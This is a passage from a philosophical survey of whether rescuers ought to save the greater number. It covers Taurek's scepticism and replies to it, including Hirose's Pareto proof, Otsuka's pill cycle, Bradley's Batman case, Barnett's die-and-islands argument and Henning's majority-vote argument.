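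Kamm's explanation is that we would not respect Fred enough if we denied him his chance to live to give Helga a small benefit. Doggett replies that somebody will die whatever we do, and that Helga has something serious to lose. If A has no complaint when we add C's claim to B's, why should Fred have one when we add Helga's to George's? And if Helga were about to lose her legs, most of us would think we ought to save George and Helga. Kamm therefore has to tell us how large a loss must be before it counts, and why. She might say that the reasons on each side in Finger are roughly equal, but then Taurek can say that the reason to save A is roughly equal to the reasons to save any number of people.

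Doggett concludes that Taurek's view handles Finger better, because on that view the reasons never combine and we may save either side. Ben Bradley, who believes the numbers count, accepts that we must save George and the finger. Doggett finds this almost as bizarre as letting five people die to save one.

Finger shows that an additional claim need not break a tie, but it is weaker evidence for Taurek than Doggett suggests. Someone who adds harms only when they are close enough in size can say that a finger is too small to matter beside a life, and that a pair of legs is not. They may be unable to say exactly where the line falls. Still, C stands to lose as much as A and B do, so her claim counts wherever we draw it.

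### A proof that adds nothing up

Iwao Hirose published a different argument in 2001, based on one of Kamm's, which compares outcomes without combining anyone's claims. It starts from three outcomes:

- X: A lives, and B and C die.
- Y: B lives, and A and C die.
- Z: B and C live, and A dies.

The proof then goes as follows:

1. X and Y are equally good. They differ only in that A and B have swapped places, and by *anonymity* a verdict must not change for that reason alone.
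2. Z is better than Y. It is better for C and worse for nobody, so this follows from the Pareto principle.
3. Therefore Z is better than X.

We use anonymity to show that saving A is as good as saving B, and the Pareto principle to show that saving both B and C is better than saving B alone, since C gains at nobody's expense. We never add C's claim to B's and weigh the total against A's. The proof works for groups of any size. With three people against two, we match the two with any two of the three and then add the third.

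Brooks objects that the rescuer cannot bring about Y, because a boat that reaches the second rock can save both B and C. Brooks thinks the only real choice is therefore between X and Z, and that to prefer Z we must count two claims against one. This seems mistaken, because we can compare outcomes that nobody can bring about. The rescuer can also bring about Y in some versions of the case. If B and C each need half of a drug, the rescuer can give B his half and pour the rest away.

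More importantly, the proof shows that Z is a better outcome than X, but we need a further premise to conclude that the rescuer must bring Z about. We can run the same proof on Finger. Saving George is as good as saving Fred, and saving George and Helga's finger is better than saving George alone, so saving George and the finger is better than saving Fred. Someone who accepts the proof and still thinks that we may save Fred must say that we may sometimes choose the worse outcome. They could then defend a coin toss between A's rock and the other rock in the same way.

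### Which step must Taurek refuse?

Taurek cannot easily reject the premises. He thinks that saving one stranger is as good as saving another, and Kamm reports that Taurek accepted the Pareto principle in conversation. He is suspicious of the idea that one outcome is simply better than another, but as Muñoz argued in 2022, he can support the premise about C without that idea, because anyone who cares about C will prefer saving both B and C to saving only B.

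So Taurek must reject the inference. It relies on *transitivity*, the principle that if one option is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Taurek's verdicts are:

- Saving B is as good as saving A.
- Saving A is as good as saving B and C.
- Saving B is worse than saving B and C.

The first two verdicts and transitivity imply that saving B is at least as good as saving B and C, which contradicts the third. Kavka had already argued in 1979 that Taurek must give up either transitivity or the Pareto principle.

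Weyma Lübbe and several others think Taurek can consistently hold that saving A is as good as saving B and C, and that saving B and C is better than saving B alone. If we could save B and C with our drug but save only B, we let C die for no reason. They say this makes saving B alone worse than saving A, which takes all of the drug. Saving B alone would then rank below the other two options, which tie, so there is no conflict with transitivity.

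Otsuka, in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, shows how such a view might work when the available options change. Suppose A, B and C are dying and a drug can save only one of them. The rescuer is about to give it to A when they find a herb that makes the drug strong enough to save any two. Now it would be wrong to save A alone, and the rescuer ought to save two people, who could be B and C. Then it becomes impossible to save A together with anyone else. We would normally expect the duty to save some pair to become a duty to save B and C, just as a borrower who must either clear a debt or pay interest must pay interest if they cannot clear it. A numbers sceptic must say instead that the rescuer may once again choose to save A alone. Otsuka finds this surprising but consistent, because saving A alone was wrong only when the rescuer could have saved someone else as well.

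One of Muñoz's three objections to Lübbe's solution is that it leads to strange rankings. Suppose that 100 people each need one per cent of a drug, and Betty needs all of it. If we save 99 of the 100, the last person dies needlessly, so Lübbe must rank this below saving Betty alone. Yet only two people die if we save the 99, and 100 die if we save Betty. Muñoz agrees that it is wrong to save 99 when we could save 100, but doubts that this makes it worse than saving Betty. Muñoz also doubts that Taurek could accept the idea behind the ranking. Taurek would ask for whom a needless death is worse than an unavoidable one, and it is no worse for the person who dies.

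The third objection is the most serious, because it grants Lübbe's ranking in the original case. Suppose that Aaron, Alex and Alice each need a third of the drug, and Betty and Boris each need half. We could save only Aaron, only Aaron and Alex, or only Betty. Each option needlessly lets at least one other person die, so we can't use this to rank saving Betty above the other two. Taurek can't rank the options by counting the needless deaths either, since he thinks that numbers do not matter. So saving Betty ties with saving Aaron, and it ties with saving Aaron and Alex, but saving Aaron and Alex is better than saving Aaron alone, so transitivity fails again.

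### Can "better" work without transitivity?

If one option is better than another because it contains more goodness, and a fixed number can measure each option's goodness, then "better than" must be transitive, just as "greater than" is for numbers. Muñoz looks for an account of value that drops one of these assumptions.

Alex Friedman proposed that an option's goodness depends on what we compare it with. If the alternative is saving both B and C, saving only B might score 1 and the alternative 2, since saving only B is needlessly worse for C. If the alternative is saving A, both options might score 2. This fits Taurek's verdicts, but Muñoz thinks it misses the reason for them. Equal scores don't distinguish A's life from B's, whereas Taurek thinks that neither life can replace the other.

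Muñoz prefers to give each option a list of scores, with one for each person:

| Option | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Save B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Save B and C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

One option is better than another if and only if it has a higher score for someone and a lower score for nobody. Saving B and C is therefore better than saving B, but neither of these options is better or worse than saving A. Each option keeps the same scores whatever we compare it with, and we get all of Taurek's verdicts without contradiction. Adding up the scores for each option would favour saving B and C, but having separate scores doesn't require us to add them up.

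Other choices seem to have the same structure. We might think that neither a cup of coffee nor a cup of tea is better than the other. Coffee at a slightly nicer temperature is better than the original coffee, but may still not be better than the tea. This suggests a reply to Scanlon, who assumes that A's and B's claims balance like equal weights, so that any additional weight tips the scale. If the claims are more like the coffee and the tea, an improvement on one side need not break the tie.

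The comparison also shows how extreme Taurek's view is. If we kept improving the coffee, it would eventually be better than the tea, but Taurek would never say that saving the larger group is better, even with a hundred lives on one side. Muñoz suggests a more moderate rule, on which one option is also better than another if its total score is higher by some fixed margin. Someone who accepted this rule could toss a coin between small groups and save the larger one when the difference is great, much as Sanders proposed.

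The scoring rule shows that Taurek's verdicts can be coherent, which many critics had doubted. But Muñoz doesn't argue that Taurek is right, and the rule gives people who find his verdicts implausible no reason to accept them.

### Three pills and four patients

A ranking of options that merely fails to be transitive is a less serious problem than one that goes in a circle. On Muñoz's scoring rule, the rescuer can always choose an option that no other option beats. Otsuka argues that some numbers sceptics cannot always do this.

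The sceptic Otsuka argues against refuses to add up different people's claims, but does compare one person's claim with another's. If we can prevent only one of two serious harms, this sceptic thinks we ought to prevent the greater. Suppose four people are paralysed in all their limbs, and we have three pills. For three of the patients, one pill restores both arms and more pills do nothing further. The fourth patient regains one limb for each pill.

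| Pills for the fourth patient | The other three patients | The fourth patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All three regain both arms | No recovery |
| 1 | Two regain both arms | One arm |
| 2 | One regains both arms | Both arms |
| 3 | No recovery | Both arms and one leg |

Giving the fourth patient no pills is better than giving him one, because that pill would restore two limbs to someone else and only one to him. For the same reason, giving him one is better than giving him two, and giving him two is better than giving him three. But giving him all three would restore three limbs to him, while giving him none would restore only two to each of the others. A sceptic who refuses to add will treat this as a choice between three limbs for one person and two for another, and so will conclude that giving him all three pills is better than giving him none. Every option is then worse than some other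 option.

People who do add up benefits can avoid this circle by saying that it is better for three people to regain both arms than for one person to regain three limbs. Scanlon may not be able to avoid it because, as Otsuka notes, he is tempted to say that we should save one person from a serious harm rather than many people from a clearly lesser one, and saying so would lead him into the same circle.

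Otsuka admits that common-sense views about adding have a similar problem. Suppose there are 26 buttons. The first spares one person an afternoon of excruciating pain, and each later button spares twice as many people a slightly milder pain, until the last spares about 34 million people a very mild one. Many of us would prefer each button to the one before it, but would prefer the first button to the last. Otsuka thinks we may be making a mistake about small differences, as we do when we reason that removing one grain can never stop a heap from being a heap. The pill case has only a few large steps, so that explanation doesn't apply to it.

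Kirsten Meyer replied in 2006 that the four patients have equally strong claims, because they are all equally badly off before we help and each would get a serious benefit. The sceptic should therefore hold a draw rather than give priority to whoever would gain more limbs. Cohen, in *Don't Count on Taurek*, thinks the size of the benefit must matter sometimes. In Cohen's example, two people are falling into separate volcanoes and we can save only one. Both would suffer terribly, but one would suffer far more, and it seems clear that we ought to save that person.

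Cohen then changes the pill case to make the differences larger. Four people will each suffer to degree 10n unless we help. For three of them, one pill reduces this to n. For the fourth, Secura, one pill reduces it to 5n, two pills to n and three pills to nothing. Each pill does more good for one of the three, sparing them 9n, than for Secura, who is spared 5n by the first pill, 4n by the second and n by the third. Yet all three pills together spare Secura 10n, more than any one of the others can gain. Cohen stipulates that a difference of n is significant, so the circle arises again.

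Cohen also argues that Otsuka's conclusion is too broad. Some numbers sceptics support a weighted lottery, and they can hold a draw in stages in which each person starts with a one-quarter chance. They can justify this because they think the number of people who would benefit matters to how we choose. Sceptics who think numbers do not matter at all cannot give this reason, so Cohen thinks the circle is still a problem for them.

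But Cohen is wrong that the argument uses nothing Taurek rejects. It needs the principle that we ought to prevent the greater of two serious harms, and Taurek denies this when he says that a bystander may save one stranger's arm rather than another's life. Muñoz makes this point about Otsuka's version. Taurek would spare the person with more to lose only when the losses are very unequal, and he could say that losing one limb and losing two are not unequal enough. So he can escape the circle, but only because he accepts a conclusion about arms and lives that most people find harder to believe than the coin toss. The argument is more damaging to a sceptic who rejects that conclusion but still refuses to count.

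### What if we are unsure who is right?

Sung thinks that we should not simply save A even if Taurek's arguments are almost entirely convincing, because saving B and C is permissible whether or not he is right. Sung compares this to taking an umbrella so light that we would not notice it, which we should do even if rain is unlikely, because it might help. The principle is *weak dominance*: if one option is at least as good as another in every possibility, and better in some, we should choose it. Sung allows that Taurek may be right about what is objectively permissible, but the argument is about what we ought to do when we cannot be sure.

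One worry is that the principle demands too much. If we could save two people from a burning building by giving up our own life, we might think that doing so is optional but give some credence to the utilitarian view that we must. Weak dominance then seems to require us to die. Sung replies that our interest in staying alive can count against taking the morally safer option. A rescuer choosing between strangers has no such interest, so the argument still applies to the rocks case.

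The argument becomes more complicated if the rescuer thinks there might be a duty to toss a coin. Saving B and C without a toss would violate that duty, as Sung accepts, but so would saving A without one. So going straight to B and C still seems at least as good as going straight to A, unless the rescuer takes seriously some view that favours the smaller group.

A follower of Taurek could reply that the same reasoning gives results in other cases that few people would accept. If one of two strangers is slightly happier than the other, utilitarians think that we ought to save the happier one, and most other people think that we may save either. By weak dominance, we should then always save the happier stranger. We can avoid this conclusion if we also give some credence to the view that it is wrong to choose between people by how happy they are. The argument therefore depends on which views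 we take seriously, and a little doubt about Taurek is not enough by itself.

Sung considers how a rescuer might decide if still unsure whether to toss a coin, hold a weighted lottery or save the larger group outright. The rescuer could weigh each view by how likely it is to be true and how wrong an act would be if that view were true. With 1,000,000 people on one side and 1,000,001 on the other, this might favour a lottery, since saving the larger group would deny nearly half of the people a chance. With 1,000,000 people against one, it might favour saving the million. But there is no agreed way to compare how wrong an act is on one theory with how wrong it is on another. Sung instead suggests acting on whichever of the remaining principles seems most likely to be true, and assumes that for most people this will be saving the greater number.

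## Would everyone have agreed in advance to save the larger group?

If people in danger don't know which group they will be in, each of them has a selfish reason to want the larger group saved. Taurek accepts this reason and uses it to explain the Coast Guard captain's duty. Several critics have since tried to use it to argue against tossing a coin.

### The owners of the ship

Taurek imagines that the islanders bought a ship together. Some may have paid more than others, but each has an equal claim on it. They need a policy that all of them can accept beforehand for emergencies in which the ship cannot reach everyone. If nobody knows where they will be when the volcano erupts, they could all accept a policy of saving as many as possible. The captain can then justify himself to the people he leaves behind by pointing out that they agreed to this, at least in theory.

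Suppose there are 100 islanders, the ship has room for everyone at either end, and the eruption will catch 80 people in the north and 20 in the south. An islander who is as likely as anyone else to be in either place has a 0.8 chance of rescue if the captain always goes to the larger group, and a 0.5 chance if he tosses a coin. Taurek does not object to counting people in this way. Nobody has to admit that his life is worth less than "two or three or three hundred others", because each islander compares only his own chances of rescue under the two policies.

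The islanders don't need to be completely ignorant of which group they will be in for this argument to work. If an islander's chance of being in the larger group is q, a policy of saving the larger group gives them a chance q of being saved, while the coin gives them one half. Anyone who is more likely than not to be in the larger group will therefore prefer the policy. Someone who is likely to be in the smaller group, perhaps because they fish off the southern tip most days, will prefer the coin, and one such person is enough to prevent unanimous agreement.

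Taurek considers the extreme case, in which most people live permanently in the north and a few live permanently in the south.

| Policy | Islander who could be anywhere | Lives in the north | Lives in the south |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the larger group | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The southerners might still buy shares in the ship, since this may be the best they can do, but they would be paying the same as the northerners and getting less. Taurek thinks that if they had enough bargaining power, they would hold out for an equal share of the benefits, a lower premium or compensation from elsewhere. The northerners might reply that it would be better if more people survived. Taurek thinks it would be less hypocritical to force the southerners to go along. He compares the policy to one that gives priority to people with IQs over 120, which nobody could present to workers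 with IQs under 100 as showing equal concern for their survival.

In a footnote he considers whether the southerners might have gained from other public spending at the northerners' expense, or whether majority rule might settle the matter. He says he despairs of finding a clear argument there and leaves the question to the theory of government.

The poorer neighbours on the second island have no shares in the ship, so there is no policy they could have agreed to. Most of them live around their northern port, and Taurek expects that the owners, if they are like most of us, will send the ship there first. He questions whether the owners can consistently do this while refusing to rank the neighbours by IQ.

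Taurek's account of the captain therefore covers fewer cases than the judgement it is meant to explain. People who say that the captain must go north do not first ask whether the islanders move around. Taurek partly concedes this when he says that most people think, "perhaps wrongly", that such a justification is available. One could extend the account by asking what the southerners would have chosen behind what the political philosopher John Rawls called a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing where they lived. But the southerners do know where they live, and Taurek gives them no reason to be bound by a choice they would have made in someone else's position.

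### Batman fills in a form twice

In an example from Bradley's *Saving People and Flipping Coins* (2009), people really don't know which group they will be in. Batman believes in giving everyone the highest equal chance of survival. The Joker has captured Alice, Bob and Carol and will divide them at random into a pair and a single person. Batman must choose beforehand which group to save, and the Joker will kill the other. Choosing the pair gives each hostage a two-thirds chance, while tossing a coin would give each of them one half. So Batman's principle requires him to choose the pair.

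The Joker then divides the hostages, putting Alice and Bob together and Carol alone. At one o'clock he finds that he has lost the form and asks Batman to fill in another. Batman's principle now requires him to toss a coin, because choosing the pair would leave Carol with no chance.

Bradley thinks no plausible principle could require Batman to change his answer. Batman already knew at noon that someone would be alone, and it makes no moral difference that it turned out to be Carol. If she now demands a coin toss, she is asking for something she would have opposed an hour earlier. Bradley also supposes that Batman knows from the start that the Joker might lose the form. In that case, it would be crazy to plan at noon to give one answer then and a different one later. Since only the rule of saving the greater number guarantees that Batman will never change his mind, Bradley concludes that the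 rule is correct.

The argument also applies to Timmermann's individualist lottery, in which Batman would spin a wheel with one sector for each hostage. If he spins it at noon to choose between the pair and the single person, each hostage's chance of being saved is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, or five ninths, which is less than the two thirds they would have if he saved the pair. If he is required to spin it only once the Joker has made the groups, he changes his mind in the same way as the believer in coin tosses.

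Timmermann claimed that rational people would accept a slightly lower chance of survival so that nobody could dismiss their claim at the outset. Bradley answers that the only reason to want a chance at one o'clock is to survive, and that anyone who wants to survive should prefer the better chance at noon. This seems right if the hostages care only about surviving. Some might also care about how others treat them if they turn out to be alone, but it is hard to believe that many would give up a sixth of their chance of living for that treatment.

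Kamm worries instead that people who did not know their position might also agree to a policy of killing one person to save five, which she thinks would be wrong. Bradley replies that anyone who thinks the killing is wrong will object to it both before and after the victim is known, so her worry gives Batman no reason to change his answer.

### Does Batman learn anything that matters?

Almeida (2010) argues in *Chance, Epistemic Probability and Saving Lives* that Batman does learn something relevant, because chances change over time. At noon Carol has a two-thirds chance of being saved if Batman chooses the pair, but at one o'clock she has none, and it would be false to tell her otherwise.

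Almeida distinguishes a person's *objective chance* of surviving, which depends on how things stand in the world, from the *epistemic probability*, which depends on what somebody knows. Suppose the Joker has made the groups but Batman has not looked at them. If Batman chooses the pair, each hostage still has an epistemic probability of two thirds. But Batman knows that one of them has an objective chance of zero, and he can call that person "C". Almeida thinks this is all Batman needs to know, because the principle is about objective chances, and so Batman should toss a coin.

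Almeida adds that if epistemic probability were what mattered, Batman ought to refuse to look at the groups, because looking would reduce the highest equal probability of rescue from two thirds to one half. This is awkward for anyone who believes in equal chances and measures them by what the rescuer knows, but not for Bradley, who would have Batman choose the pair whether or not he looks.

*In Defense of Batman* (Lang and Lawlor 2013) offers two replies. One is that equal respect can require different acts at different times. If the Joker asked only at noon, Batman would choose the pair, and if he asked only at one o'clock, Batman would toss a coin. Neither answer is absurd for someone who believes in equal chances, so it need not be absurd to give both when the Joker asks twice.

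Their other reply is that Batman should repeat his first answer, but not because the pair is larger. Suppose the Joker has only Alice and Bob. Batman tosses a coin at noon, Bob wins, and the Joker loses the form. A second toss would put Bob back in the danger that the first toss had released him from. In the same way, whoever ended up in the pair was safe from noon onwards. Lang and Lawlor prefer this reply in Bradley's example. But if the Joker tears up the form and reveals that he had already made the groups, they think Batman's first choice protected nobody, and Batman should toss a coin.

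It is hard to see why tearing up a form should differ so much from losing it, since neither the torn form nor the lost one has protected anybody by one o'clock. The reply about different times is stronger. It leaves the two sides disagreeing about whether it matters that we can now say who will die, which Bradley's example was supposed to settle.

The reply about Bob does have one advantage. Bradley accepts that his argument also lets very small benefits decide who lives. Suppose that all three hostages have sore throats. The Joker will put one hostage on his left and another on his right, and will kill one of these two. If Batman saves the person on the right, the Joker will also cure the third hostage's sore throat. At noon all three slightly prefer that Batman save the person on the right. If he may not change his mind later, a sore throat can decide which of two people dies. Kamm objects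 to this, as she does in the case of Helga's finger, but Bradley accepts both results. On Lang and Lawlor's account, Batman sticks to his answer only because he has already given it, so his case doesn't show what a rescuer should do when facing the choice for the first time.

### Is the placing of people already a lottery?

Bradley also considers the objection that Carol already had her chance when the Joker made the groups, so Batman doesn't owe her another. He thinks this would prove too much. If everyone on Taurek's island had drifted there in separate canoes, and random currents had decided which end each canoe reached, then everyone would have had a chance of reaching the more crowded end. By the same reasoning, we ought to save the larger group without tossing a coin. But it would be strange if our duty depended on whether the currents were truly random.

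Others have accepted this conclusion. Walden (2014), in *The Aid That Leaves Something to Chance*, imagines three people on one island and two on another. A monster will kill whoever is still there in an hour, and the rescuer knows nothing that distinguishes the people. Walden argues that, from the rescuer's point of view, who ended up on which island is as much a matter of chance as a coin toss. He calls this "God's Lottery", though he doesn't suppose that anyone is holding it, and he takes the people on the larger island to have won.

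Walden argues that whatever makes a coin toss fair also makes the placing of people on the islands fair, though he does not try to show that the placing is a real lottery. If fairness requires equal objective chances, a coin is no better than the islands, because if earlier events determine everything, a coin's fall is as fixed as a castaway's landing. If only subatomic events are truly random, fair rescuers would need expensive laboratory equipment instead of a coin. And if fairness requires equal chances given what the rescuer knows, each person had a three-fifths chance of being on the larger island.

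This is a good answer to Almeida, who needs an objective difference between Carol's position and the coin. Almeida could still claim there is one if coin tosses are truly random, since Batman's toss is yet to happen and the Joker's draw is over. But a rescuer who doubts that coins are random would then have no reason to use one, and few people who favour the coin seem to think their view depends on physics.

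Walden compares the chance that each of the five people has under four procedures, for a rescuer who does not know who is where:

- Go to the larger island: 3/5.
- Draw one person's name and go to that person's island: 3/5 × 3/5 + 2/5 × 2/5 = 13/25.
- Toss a coin between the islands: 1/2.
- Rescue nobody: 0.

Walden thinks the procedures are equally fair because each gives everyone an equal chance, so the good of saving more people only has to break the tie. Taurek would reject that tie-breaker because he denies that saving more people is in itself better. But he doesn't need it to choose the larger island, because going there gives everyone the highest equal chance, which was the purpose of the coin toss.

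Suppose the rescuer looks through binoculars and sees that a particular person is on the smaller island. That person's chance of having won is now zero, but Walden argues that the rescuer has learned nothing of moral importance. If the rescuer learned instead that somebody on the smaller island was wearing a blue hat, we could say that the man in the blue hat had no chance. That would not make a fair procedure unfair. The rescuer could even stay in the office, use the name "Harry" for whoever on the smaller island has the most hairs, and say that Harry had no chance.

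Walden limits the argument to goods that we cannot divide. We should not tell poor people that they lost God's Lottery, because we can share money more equally without a lottery. He also warns that a real rescuer usually knows much more about the people involved than the rescuer in the example.

Taurek's permanent southerners have a stronger complaint than the man in the blue hat. Before a coin toss, they can hope to win, but if they were born in the south, they could never have hoped that God's Lottery would put them in the north. Walden's lottery gives them an equal chance only from the point of view of a rescuer who does not know them.

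### Six people, one die and sixty-four plans

Critics of Bradley's example can point to the hour between Batman's two choices. Zach Barnett's *Save the Five* uses a case with only one moment of choice. Six people are numbered 1 to 6. Somebody rolled a die yesterday, and the person whose number came up goes to a small island while the other five go to a big one. Nobody knows the result, and we must decide now where to send the only ship.

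Barnett starts with one person, Alex, and two buttons. The first saves Alex only if the die came up 1, and the second only if it did not. We should clearly press the second, which gives Alex a five-sixths chance instead of one sixth. Someone who denied this would presumably also have to say that we need not raise a person's chance from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, which comes close to denying that we have any duty to rescue people.

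Now suppose we have a pair of buttons like this for each of the six people. The "small" button saves a person only if their number came up, and the "big" button saves them only if it did not. Pressing "small" for everyone has the same result as sending the ship to the small island, and pressing "big" for everyone has the same result as sending it to the big island. Each choice is just like the one about Alex, so it seems we must press "big" every time.

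A critic might object that a series of choices can differ from a single choice, so Barnett combines the six choices into one. We must adopt one of 2⁶ = 64 possible plans, each of which specifies a button for every person. If a plan has "small" for somebody, changing it to "big" for that person alone raises their chance of survival from one sixth to five sixths and leaves everybody else's unchanged. Barnett's premise is that we ought to raise a person's chance of survival whenever doing so makes no difference to anybody else. This rules out every plan except the one with "big" for everyone, which sends the ship to the five.

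The number of survivors depends on how many people have the "big" button:

| People with "big" | Survivors if the die picked one of them | Survivors if it picked someone else | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cannot happen | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 4.33 |
| 6 | 5 | cannot happen | 5 |

Barnett considers one person's chance at a time, without using the averages or weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

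We need 64 plans, even though the big island obviously gives everyone a better chance than the small one, because some moral theories sometimes imply that we should not do what gives everyone the best prospects. Hare (2016), in *Should we wish well to all?*, lists certain forms of egalitarianism among them. Such a theory may give more weight to how unequal the outcome will be than to anybody's chances beforehand. Hare argues that these theories are mistaken, because we may do what is best for one person's prospects, and many dealings with individuals can make up a dealing with a group. Barnett's plans apply this argument to Taurek.

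A numbers sceptic who still denies that we must send the ship to the five takes what Barnett calls the *hard line*, and there are two main ways to defend it. One is to choose one of the six plans that have "small" for exactly one person, because no other plan could save all six. Some contractualists judge a plan by the complaints that people will have once they know the outcome, and might prefer a plan that could leave nobody with a complaint. But this gives one person a one-sixth chance instead of five sixths and improves no one else's chance. It saves all six only one time in six, and otherwise two people die instead of one. (Barnett's table puts the worst result of such a plan at no survivors, but this is a slip, since four people always survive.)

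The other hard-line defence is to accept that we must press "big" for everyone when we have all 64 plans, but deny that we must choose the big island when there are only two options. Barnett finds it odd that adding plans nobody wants could create a duty. Otsuka's herb example showed that a numbers sceptic can consistently hold that a duty depends on which options are available. But the sceptic would still have to explain why we may choose the small island when the big one would give everyone a better chance.

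The hard line is therefore hard to accept, and Taurek probably would not have taken it. The joint owners in his example know no more about their future than Barnett's six people do, and he found nothing wrong with their agreement.

### How well must we know the person we leave behind?

The natural reply, which Barnett calls the *soft line*, is that we must save the five when we do not know who is where, but need not do so in Taurek's original case. The sceptic then has to explain what changes between the two cases.

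One possibility is that the facts are now settled, whether or not we know them. In an earlier version of *Save the Five*, which Barnett published on a philosophy blog in 2021, the die is rolled at midnight and nobody can learn the result until morning. On this view, we must save the five if we decide at 11.59, but may toss a coin or save the one if we decide at 12.01. A reader of the blog accepted this and said the difference is huge, because only after midnight is there a particular person we would be leaving to die. Barnett compared a lottery in which the organisers secretly draw the winning number before they sell any tickets. Most people would probably call it fair, but Barnett admitted having no argument against someone who disagreed.

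If our knowledge makes the difference, how much do we have to know? Suppose we use the name "Sam" for whoever is on the small island. We can now say that Sam will die if we go to the five, but we have only made up a name. Almeida's Batman does the same when he calls the lone hostage "C". Almeida concludes that Batman knows enough to toss a coin, while Barnett finds it obvious that Batman has learned nothing.

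Muñoz's scoring rule, applied to chances instead of lives, shows the difficulty more precisely. If we label people by their numbers, going to the big island instead of the small one raises everyone's score from one sixth to five sixths, so it is better. If we label the person on the small island "Sam", going to the big island lowers Sam's score from 1 to 0, and neither option is better. The facts and our evidence are the same in both cases, so applying the rule requires a reason to prefer one set of labels.

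Barnett then adds information little by little. We might give the six people letters in alphabetical order of their surnames and learn that Person B is on the small island. We might learn that person's full name, then their social security number, and then see a photograph. None of these facts seems important enough to cancel a duty to save five people. Barnett admitted in the 2021 discussion that photographs make Taurek's view more tempting, but thought this was a reason to distrust the temptation, since people's looks obviously should not matter.

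The most promising answer for the sceptic comes from Hare's work on what it is to know your victim. Perhaps knowing a lot about somebody's life matters, even if knowing their name and face does not. Hare does not apply this idea to Taurek. In the blog discussion, Muñoz defended something similar with an example about jobs. If all we know about two options is that they are jobs, we should be indifferent between them, and any small advantage should decide the matter. Once we know that one is a rewarding career in the arts and the other a lucrative career in business, five dollars more a week need not decide it. Nobody can say exactly how much we have to learn before a small advantage stops being decisive, so Taurek is not alone in being unable to draw a precise line.

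Richard Chappell, who runs the blog, suggested that the line need not be arbitrary, because only facts about what is valuable in a person's life would count. On his view, we might have to save Beth and Case rather than Ann until we learn about Ann's projects and what a devoted mother she is. Barnett asked what we should do if we know both Ann and Beth well, but not which of them is on the small island. Chappell thought we would have to save the five, and admitted that this looked ad hoc. He also doubted that Ann's being a painter could matter if one of the five were a painter just like her.

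The published version of *Save the Five* concludes that we should help the larger group when choosing between strangers, including when we give to people far away whom we will never meet. It leaves open whether some kind of knowledge about the people could matter. At most, Taurek's view would apply when we know all six people well and have no special concern for any of them, which is rare.

This seems a fair assessment of the argument when everyone's place is known, but it needs qualifying. The argument proceeds by small steps, and someone could accept that no single fact cancels the duty while holding that enough facts together do. The problem with that position is that our duty to the five would then depend on how much we had read about the one, so a rescue service could create or remove the duty by choosing whether to read that person's file.

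The other concerns what the people in danger know. Barnett says that presumably only the rescuers' knowledge matters, so it makes no difference if the six already know where they are. The premise about chances supports this, but Taurek wanted a policy that the captain could justify to each person. If the rescuers know nobody's location, they can tell each person that sending the ship to the five is most likely to save them. The person on the small island could radio back that it certainly won't. The rescuers would have learned only that this person is there, yet they could no longer give them the justification that Taurek asked for. Permanent southerners are always in this position.

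### Giving the castaways a vote

A southerner who knows that the policy offers no chance of rescue might still have to accept a fair decision that went the other way. Henning (2023), in *Numbers without aggregation*, therefore asks what the people in danger would decide now, knowing where they are. The argument goes as follows:

1. People whose lives depend on a rescue have equal claims to a say in it.
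2. To respect these claims, we should give each of them as much influence as impartiality allows.
3. Majority rule does this.
4. If each person votes to be saved, majority rule will send the rescuer to the larger group.

Henning supports the first step with a case in which a rescuer would prefer to save two people rather than one, but all three contact the boat and ask for an equal-chance lottery instead. Henning thinks the rescuer should do as they ask, even if their request is a mistake, and should also comply if only a majority asks. We likewise respect a patient's decision about surgery whether or not it is in the patient's best interest. So Henning does not always support saving the greater number. Many countries put patients who need several organs on transplant waiting lists, although those organs could save several other people. Henning has no objection if the people affected helped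 to make the rules democratically.

Taurek would reply that the boat belongs to the rescuer, who is as free to choose how to use it as David is with his own drug. Henning answers that David may decide what happens to his drug both because he owns it and because his life depends on it, while the rescuer only owns the boat. Henning adds that if a boat's owner refused to save anybody, other people could take the boat and use it, so ownership does not settle who decides. Henning's answer has the same structure as Parfit's reply about agent-relative permissions, and it succeeds for the same reason.

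Henning's claim that majority rule gives everyone as much influence as possible relies on a theorem that K. O. May proved in 1952. Suppose a group must choose between two options, and its voting rule always gives a definite verdict, ignores who cast which vote, and favours neither option in advance. Suppose also that when the group is tied, one person moving towards an option makes that option win. May showed that majority rule is the only rule that meets these conditions.

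This may seem to be aggregation under another name, since the rescuer goes where there are more votes. Henning answers that the vote is meant to share power equally, and that it does not always please the greater number. Suppose thirteen people vote on three options. Five rank X first, four rank Y first, and four rank Z first, and the eight who prefer Y or Z all rank X last. X wins under plurality rule, the usual extension of majority rule, though most of the voters like it least.

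The more serious rival is *lottery voting*, which Ben Saunders and Adriano Mannino have proposed for these cases. Everyone votes, and we draw one vote at random and follow it. Each vote raises the chance of the option it supports, and the rule treats people and options impartially. May's theorem does not exclude it, because the theorem applies only to rules that give a definite verdict. If we can save either one person or two others, and everyone votes for their own rescue, the one has a one-third chance of being saved.

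Henning objects that if chances matter so much, people should be able to vote for chances as well as for outcomes, and that lottery voting can then be manipulated. Suppose that eight of nine voters want the larger group to have a 0.9 chance, and the ninth wants it to have 0.8. If the ninth knows how the others will vote, he can vote for a chance of zero. The overall chance is then (8 × 0.9 + 0)/9 = 0.8, which is what he wanted and everyone else opposed. This shows that we should not combine lottery voting with votes on chances. A supporter of lottery voting could ask people only whom to rescue. Henning calls this restriction unjustified, but a rule that works for one question need not work for every question, so the case against lotteries is weaker than the rest of the argument.

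Usually nobody can vote. Henning thinks we should then act on our best guess about how people would vote. If firemen can save either my friend's diary or her stamps, and I know she would choose the stamps, I should tell them to save the stamps even if I think she would be better off with the diary. When we know nothing else about the people on two islands, we should assume that each of them would vote to be saved. Unlike people behind the veil of ignorance, these imagined voters know which island they are on.

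Henning's argument therefore applies where there is neither the agreement Taurek relies on nor the chances Barnett relies on. On the settled island, the 80 outvote the 20, whatever the captain and the islanders know about each other. But the argument makes the duty to save the larger group oddly indirect. Henning accepts that, as far as the argument goes, a captain who goes north without caring what the islanders want wrongs them as much as one who goes south. Most people would say that the captain who went north at least saved the right people.

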